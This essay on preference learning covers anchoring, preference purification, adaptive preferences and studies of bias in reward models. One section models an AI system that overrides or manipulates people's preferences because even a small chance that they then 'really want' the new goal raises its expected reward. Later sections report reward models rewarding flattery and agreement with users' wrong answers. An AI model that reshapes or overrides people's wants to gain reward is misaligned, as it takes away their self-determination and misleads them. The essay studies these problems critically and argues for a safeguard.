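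Unfamiliarity with the product doesn't explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40, and those not asked about a payment first wanted 44. Even the 44 cents may not be an undistorted price, because everyone had also studied a display of possible payments from 5 cents to a dollar, with the low ones more common, and that could have acted as an anchor too.

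Sometimes a person may have no prior preference to distort. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report cases in which people had sampled an experience and still had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

### Leaving out suspect choices

Economists have traditionally assumed that people's choices show what they prefer, an approach called revealed preference. By that standard, a student with high digits simply values the keyboard at $56. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

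Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a stricter test. One option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The test never overrules anyone's choices, which fits Bernheim's description of the approach as defining welfare by choice rather than well-being. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. She would always take the keyboard over $10, and $60 over the keyboard, so the test ranks those options. But it doesn't rank the keyboard against amounts between $16 and $56, so it gives a helper no guidance in that range.

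The two economists suggest narrowing such gaps by ignoring choices made in "suspect" situations, where something impairs a person's attention, handling of information or ability to carry out a decision. If Ana picks her dessert during an upsetting phone call, the learner would disregard that choice. The rule is useful when someone can recognise the impairment without first deciding which choice was right. It doesn't help with the keyboard. High digits don't seem to impair a student's reasoning any more than low ones do, so the rule would remove both prices or neither.

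*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a similar case, in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

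They also cite a study of workers who chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. So a learner that trusts Ana's advance orders over her choices at the counter still has to decide whether to trust the orders she places after lunch or those she places in the late afternoon.

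### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports the idea, calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler set a demanding standard for it, which is what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

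Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues, for example, consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The researchers would fit a model that includes the patient's distorted sense of probability and extra dislike of losses, replace both with what they regard as unbiased values, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment. In effect, they specify the planner and then infer what the patient wants from the survey answers.

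Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but never reasons badly, lacks information or loses self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he will still feel drawn to the one at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. In that case Joe has no hidden preference for a learner to recover. If we required a rational agent to always rank the two, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, which would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

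Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't need the inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, or coherence. This may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help a learner choose a price. Coherence requires a student to value the mug equally whether she is choosing it or selling it, and a value of $3, $5 or $7 would meet that requirement.

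The critics accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the cheaper one is better whatever the customer's tastes. Anchoring falls between a plain mistake and a matter of taste. The student would presumably give the taste of the chocolate as a reason for paying more, but would be embarrassed to give her social security number as one. Her own view of what counts as a reason is fair grounds for calling the number's influence a distortion, though it doesn't reveal what she would have paid without that influence.

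### Antisocial and adaptive preferences

Some preferences seem wrong to act on even when the person who holds them has made no error. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice when calculating what would be best for everyone. He based morality on goodwill towards others, which gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended filtering out some preferences before a society adds up the rest, instead of relying only on rights to block the worst results.

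A learner can disregard a preference when deciding how to help someone without treating it as a mistake. Suppose an employer would rather not work with speakers of a low-status dialect. If he sincerely wants this, a learner that recorded the preference as a mistake would predict his hiring badly. The learner should record what he wants but give it no weight in deciding what to do for him. Refusing to help him exclude people is also much less intrusive than changing what he wants.

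Adaptive preferences are harder, because the person they harm is usually the one who holds them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the example of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's preference changed because he could not get the grapes, and he did not notice the change. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to want what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to severe poverty, arguing that people who have long been deprived may learn to expect little and complain little. Li (2026) says in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that such preferences may not reflect what people would want if they were rational and well informed.

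The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with others'. A learner that relied on what they complained about before the programme would have ranked clean water low. Nussbaum proposes a list of things that every person should be able to have or do, including being well nourished. A learner could use the list to notice deprivation that people don't report, but somebody has to write and defend it.

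Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against assuming that deprived people are poor judges of their own lives. Someone who appears to accept deprivation may be making a sensible trade-off among bad options. Suppose a woman eats last and least in her household. She may want more food but know that she would lose the support of her husband's family if she asked for it. An outsider who concludes that she doesn't know her own interests has misread her, and may take away the support she was protecting. Khader recommends working with the people concerned to decide what should change.

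New options can provide evidence, as the course without a certificate did for Ben. If the woman eats as much as everyone else once she can without penalty, she wanted the food all along. If she still eats little, the learner can't tell whether this is a settled preference or a habit that remains after its cause is gone.

### The observer's values in the true self

People distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make every day, so developers might ask raters what somebody really wants. But experiments on the "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person, suggest that the answers would depend on the raters' own values.

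In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked 130 people about characters who had changed, for instance from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the other way round. People were more likely to attribute a change to the character's true self if it was for the better. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. On average they attributed 2.7 of the good changes to the true self, 2.1 of the bad ones and 1.5 of the neutral ones. The effect was weaker than in the original experiment, and it was reversed for a character who was a boss, whose true self more people saw in a change for the worse than in a change for the better.

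Newman, Bloom and Knobe had also compared 201 observers with different politics. In the replication, participants rated on a nine-point scale how much a change showed a person's true self emerging. Liberals gave an average of 6.1 to liberal changes, such as coming to support the environment, and 4.9 to conservative changes, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave them 5.6 and 6.6. The difference was much larger than in the original study. A few of the changes were hardly political, such as a greedy person becoming generous, which was counted as liberal, but that doesn't explain why conservatives favoured the conservative ones.

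*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, reports a similar tendency to see the true self as good in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of other people. It also describes an earlier study in which participants considered a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to assign the desire to his true self, and conservatives the belief. A learner that relied on the liberals' judgments would treat his belief as the distortion, while one that relied on the conservatives' judgments would treat his desire as the distortion, even though both learners had the same facts about him.

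In another experiment that De Freitas and colleagues mention, people thought that a nation's good laws reflected its true essence more than its bad laws did. A nation has no mind to read, so this suggests the tendency doesn't come from insight into what people want.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) report in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that moral views also affect judgements about what a person values and whether the person has shown weakness of will. A rater who approves of healthy eating may therefore decide that Ana values fruit and gives in to cake, while one who disapproves of dieting may decide that she values cake and gives in to social pressure. If people mostly do want to be good, raters will often be right to assume so, but raters disagree about what is good.

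### When changing people pays

A machine that can influence people may also be able to change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Anchoring would work in the same way. A shop's program could display a high number, sell a keyboard for $50 and count the sale as proof that the customer wanted it at that price.

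Their appendix models an extreme version, in which a machine can either leave a person alone or override them, making them pursue a goal it chooses. The person's behaviour afterwards could mean that they still want what they always wanted and the machine has forced them to act against it. It could also mean that they are as rational as ever and, once overridden, really want the new goal. Most people would dismiss the second explanation, but the person's behaviour can't rule it out.

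Even a small probability for that account can make overriding worthwhile. Let ε be the probability that the person would really want the new goal, N the reward they would then get from it, V the reward from being left alone, and W the reward that the overridden person would get by their original wants. A machine that maximises expected reward will override whenever

$$\varepsilon N + (1 - \varepsilon) W > V$$

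Suppose a woman can earn up to one point a day for 100 days. Her own wants are hard to satisfy, so she gets 60 points if the machine leaves her alone. The machine could instead make her care about pressing a button every morning, which is so easy that she would earn all 100 points. If pressing the button hardly disturbs the rest of her life, she still gets 59.8 points by her original wants. With ε at 1%, the expected reward from overriding her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 ≈ 60.2. This is more than 60, so the machine would change her even though it considers the account that favors doing so 99% likely to be false.

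That calculation assumed that the woman chooses perfectly. If a person chooses badly, the machine can gain without a new goal, by making them pursue their existing wants more efficiently. Suppose Ana chooses cake over fruit on 80% of days, and the dessert she prefers is worth one point while the other is worth none. For 30 days, a helper can either let her choose or bring her fruit every day.

| What is true of Ana | Points if she chooses | Points if the helper always brings fruit |
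|---|---|---|
| She wants fruit and takes cake on impulse | 6 | 30 |
| She wants cake | 24 | 0 |

If *q* is the probability that she wants fruit, bringing fruit has an expected value of 30*q* and letting her choose has one of 6*q* + 24(1 − *q*). The first is larger whenever *q* is above one half. So a helper that only maximises expected reward will take the decision away from her whenever it thinks her habit is more likely than not a mistake. It can't get *q* from her behaviour alone, so whether it overrides her may depend on the opinions of whoever supplied its assumptions.

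Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret. A machine overrides someone when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, judged by their real wants. Manipulative adverts count as overriding under this definition, provided the learner has those wants right. But the definition has no natural baseline, so a machine that fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the model doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

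### What a safeguard would cost

These results suggest that judging a choice to be a distortion shouldn't be enough to permit a helper to act against it. A helper that suspects Ana of impulsiveness could tell her so, ask her about it or offer her fruit, but would bring her cake if she still asked for it. It would also get no credit for satisfying wants it had produced, so it would gain nothing from the button or the high number.

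The safeguard can cause a large loss. If the helper is right to be 90% sure that Ana wants fruit, bringing it every day for 30 days is worth 27 points on average, while letting her choose is worth 7.8. The safeguard therefore loses as much as 19 points, unless the conversation changes what she does. Letting the person choose may be acceptable despite that loss when an adult is picking her own dessert, but it is much less acceptable when a small child is reaching for a bottle of bleach. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and someone has to decide who they cover.

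Denying the helper credit for new wants also removes its incentive to change people for the better, for example by persuading the employer to give up his prejudice. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their choices, from exploiting flaws in how they decide. A safeguard could allow rational persuasion and forbid exploiting those flaws. But Sunstein and Thaler point out that some influence is unavoidable. For example, a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and that placement affects what people choose.

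The safeguard is least satisfactory when deprivation has shaped the objection itself. A woman who has learned to think she deserves less food than her husband may refuse the helper's offer of more, and the helper would have to accept her answer.

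## How can a harmful bias be found in a trained preference learner?

A helper that lets people overrule it does less harm when its assumptions are wrong, but developers still have to find those assumptions to correct them. They can't simply read them from a reward model's billions of parameters, so researchers look for them in the model's scores. They change one feature of an answer, compare the model's accuracy for different groups of people, retrain it from a different starting point, or work out which other reward functions would fit the same data.

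### "I am a woman"

In a swap test, a researcher makes two versions of an answer that differ in one feature and compares their scores. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on Reddit comments, using upvotes to decide which of two comments was better, then added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of comments the models had to judge.

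A model trained on a legal-advice forum compared two copies of the same comment, each with one of the two sentences added, and preferred the woman's version about 90% of the time. It preferred the woman's version to the original comment 98.8% of the time. A model that ignored the sentences would have preferred the woman's version 50% of the time in both comparisons.

Such a preference might not change the model's choice when one comment is clearly better. So Kumar and colleagues also added the sentences to pairs of different comments and counted how often the model still picked the better one.

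| Added to the better comment | Added to the worse comment | Model picks the better comment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | Nothing | 88% |
| Nothing | "I am a woman." | 61% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |

Adding "I am black." to the worse comment lowered accuracy by 15 points.

### Retraining from a different starting point

The preference could have come from the underlying language model or from the Reddit data. To find out, Kumar and colleagues tested several language models on the same comments before any preference training. The models' preferences differed. One strongly preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", for example, and another preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "woman" and "black", so the data are the likely source. When the training data instead contained answers written by AI systems,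 the reward models gave the highest scores to comments that stated no identity.

The comparison doesn't show what in the Reddit data caused the preference. Voters may have favoured women, or people who mentioned their identity may have had relevant experience and given better advice.

This is a prior-sensitivity check. A Bayesian can run one by changing the prior and repeating the calculation, and the closest equivalent for a reward model is to change the base model. If the conclusions change, the data did not settle the question, as with the three learners that watched Ana's lunches and reached different conclusions about which dessert she wanted. Christian and colleagues found such a change for "love" and "freedom", which suggests that the difference came from the base model. But reaching the same conclusion doesn't show that it is sound, because models may all have learned the same bias,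 as Kumar and colleagues' models had.

### African American Language

Changing the dialect of test questions and answers can reveal whether a reward model serves one group of speakers worse than another. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used a program to translate 1,843 questions into the dialect, along with a better and a worse answer to each. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

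All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the PIN example, one model preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in the dialect it preferred the answer that gave away the PIN.

The models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. This result did not hold up well on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured the dialect, mostly by small amounts. These texts were not an ideal test, because they were mainly tweets without a question, which reward models don't normally score. But the program's translations may have sounded odd. When speakers of the dialect rated social media posts translated by some of the same rules, the posts scored 4.7 out of 5 for keeping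 the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. Some of the apparent bias against the dialect may be a bias against awkward writing.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) kept the correct answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the models favoured standard English in questions about algorithms and the dialect in questions about planning. A developer who tested only one of these subjects could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

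The source is harder to identify than in the Reddit experiment. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference data and consider this a partial explanation. Elle found that the problem starts earlier, in the base models. All nine models tested predicted the dialect less well than standard English, on average giving each piece of text a little over half the probability they gave standard English. But Elle did not train any models, so the study can't show how much each stage contributes.

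### Averages that hide a group

A high average score can conceal poor results for a small group. Suppose 90% of a model's test questions come from one community and 10% from another. If the model is right 95% of the time for the first and 45% for the second, its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

although it would serve the smaller community better by tossing a coin.

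Biases can also cancel each other out in an overall score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, asked reward models to choose between sentences that followed a stereotype and sentences that reversed it. One leading model chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 43% of those about race, yet its overall rate of 51% looked neutral. Another model had almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, but chose the gender stereotype 67% of the time in the paired-sentence test. Across 24 models, those ranked higher on a standard benchmark tended to choose fewer racial and religious stereotypes, but not fewer gender stereotypes.

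Researchers can also compare a model's opinions with those of different groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) did this with survey questions on social, economic and political subjects, and found that reward models consistently agreed with some groups more than others. However, how closely a model matched people's opinions overall depended more on the model than on the group it was compared with. A company's choice of a ready-made reward model therefore affects whose opinions are rewarded.

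Delphi, a system that judges whether everyday actions are right or wrong, shows why the choice of test matters. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data contain 1.7 million judgements from existing data sets, labelled by crowdworkers. Delphi did well on its own benchmark, but in a 2025 journal article its developers acknowledged that it had limited awareness of other cultures. The benchmark could hardly have revealed this, because its questions came from the same collection as the training data. If the crowdworkers thought a foreign custom was rude, Delphi would score a point for agreeing with them. Finding the error requires judgements from people who know the custom.

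*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises a further objection to Delphi. It argues that even a perfectly representative collection of people's moral judgements would only describe what they think, whereas a machine that issues moral judgements tells people what they ought to do. Better sampling would make Delphi reflect public opinion more accurately, but would not answer this objection.

### Flattery, length and vagueness

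For features of style, researchers can change one feature of an answer and compare which version the model prefers with which version people prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

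Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of these judges 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, which would look like a serious bias if lists shouldn't matter, but people preferred it about as often. People chose flattery about 50% of the time, and reward models chose it about as often, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

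Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, they had done so 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned the raters' slight preference for jargon into a strong one.

Newer reward models may instead be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a maths problem, then made the correct one longer. An older model became more likely to pick it, but several newer ones became less likely to, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the old preference for length. All five models also favoured agreement with the user. On questions they otherwise got right, they preferred a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time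 if the user had suggested it.

Clear instructions don't necessarily prevent a harmful bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model used written principles that discourage flattery to choose between answers. Researchers then fitted a reward model to its choices, with a separate weight for each of several features. The weight on flattery was positive. In this case the bias came from the language model, not the principles.

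### More than one reward function

Reward models often learn to score longer answers higher because good answers in their training data also tend to be long. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so the data may not distinguish a superficial feature from a real part of quality.

Suppose every comparison is between a long, accurate answer and a short, inaccurate one, and raters choose the first 73% of the time. If accuracy is worth *a* points and length *b* points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

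$$a + b = 1$$

Accuracy could be worth everything and length nothing, or the reverse. A learner that reports a single pair of weights, such as half a point each, hides this. If it reports every pair of non-negative weights that fits, the developer can see that raters might prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, inaccurate one anywhere from 27% to 73% of the time. That comparison is also the one to ask raters about next. If they choose the short, accurate answer 73% of the time, then *a* − *b* = 1, so accuracy is worth one point and length is worth nothing.

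Nobody can list every reward function that a large neural network might have learned. A rough substitute is to train several models and look for cases where they disagree. Neither method would reveal a mistake that all the raters make.

### Do corrections work?

Several methods reduce the bias they target. Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training example with randomly chosen statements of identity. The statements then had much less effect on accuracy, and the model remained almost as accurate on ordinary comments. Training with statements about gender also reduced the effect of those about race. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 points for vagueness. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the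 models had already favored flattery slightly less than people did.

Fein and colleagues found directions in the model's internal representations that corresponded to length and to expressions of doubt, and removed them. This reduced both biases and hardly changed the model's performance on a general benchmark. The method did not work for flattery, because the model also became less willing to agree with users who were right.

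Correcting one bias can also cause another problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward model's scores, but subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as they intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had not reduced its accuracy. The penalty probably discouraged expressions of doubt because they make answers longer.

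Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not show whether the correction removed a bias or only moved it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can give identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. The difference appears only in the new answers that a language model produces after training on the corrected rewards. They also reviewed 30 published studies of corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to tell the two apart.

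*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns which superficial features a trained reward model responds to and adjusts the model for each new data set. The method improved five reward models by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. Language models that used the corrected rewards gave less wordy and less flattering answers of about the same quality.

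Most of these methods require someone to suspect a bias first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find unsuspected ones by generating possible explanations for a reward model's choices and testing them with rewritten answers. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six features that a language model might exploit to get extra points, though someone still had to decide that those points were undeserved.

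### When should a swap make no difference?

A swap test measures how much a feature affects the score. To call that effect a harmful bias, we have to assume that the feature shouldn't matter. This assumption is easy to accept when a reward model becomes worse at recognising good answers because the user speaks African American Language. It is less clear for "I am a woman", which is irrelevant to most legal questions but relevant to a question about what giving birth is like.

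People disagree much more about politeness. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his first poem, and two answers make the same criticism, one bluntly and one politely. A reward model gives the polite answer an extra point. Someone who thinks only the content of criticism matters will call this a bias, while someone who thinks kindness is part of a good answer will see nothing wrong and would object if a developer "corrected" it. They can disagree about this even if they agree on every measurement of the model.

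Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of comparing models with a majority of people seems reasonable for politeness, but it assumes that the majority is right. It would be a bad test for dialect, because if most raters looked down on African American Language, a reward model that did the same would pass.

Asking the people affected is better, although their answer may contradict the assumption behind a swap test. Mire and colleagues found that reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher even when the user wrote in African American Language, and they consider this a harm. But they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who made reward models indifferent between the two might be removing a preference that some of those speakers share.
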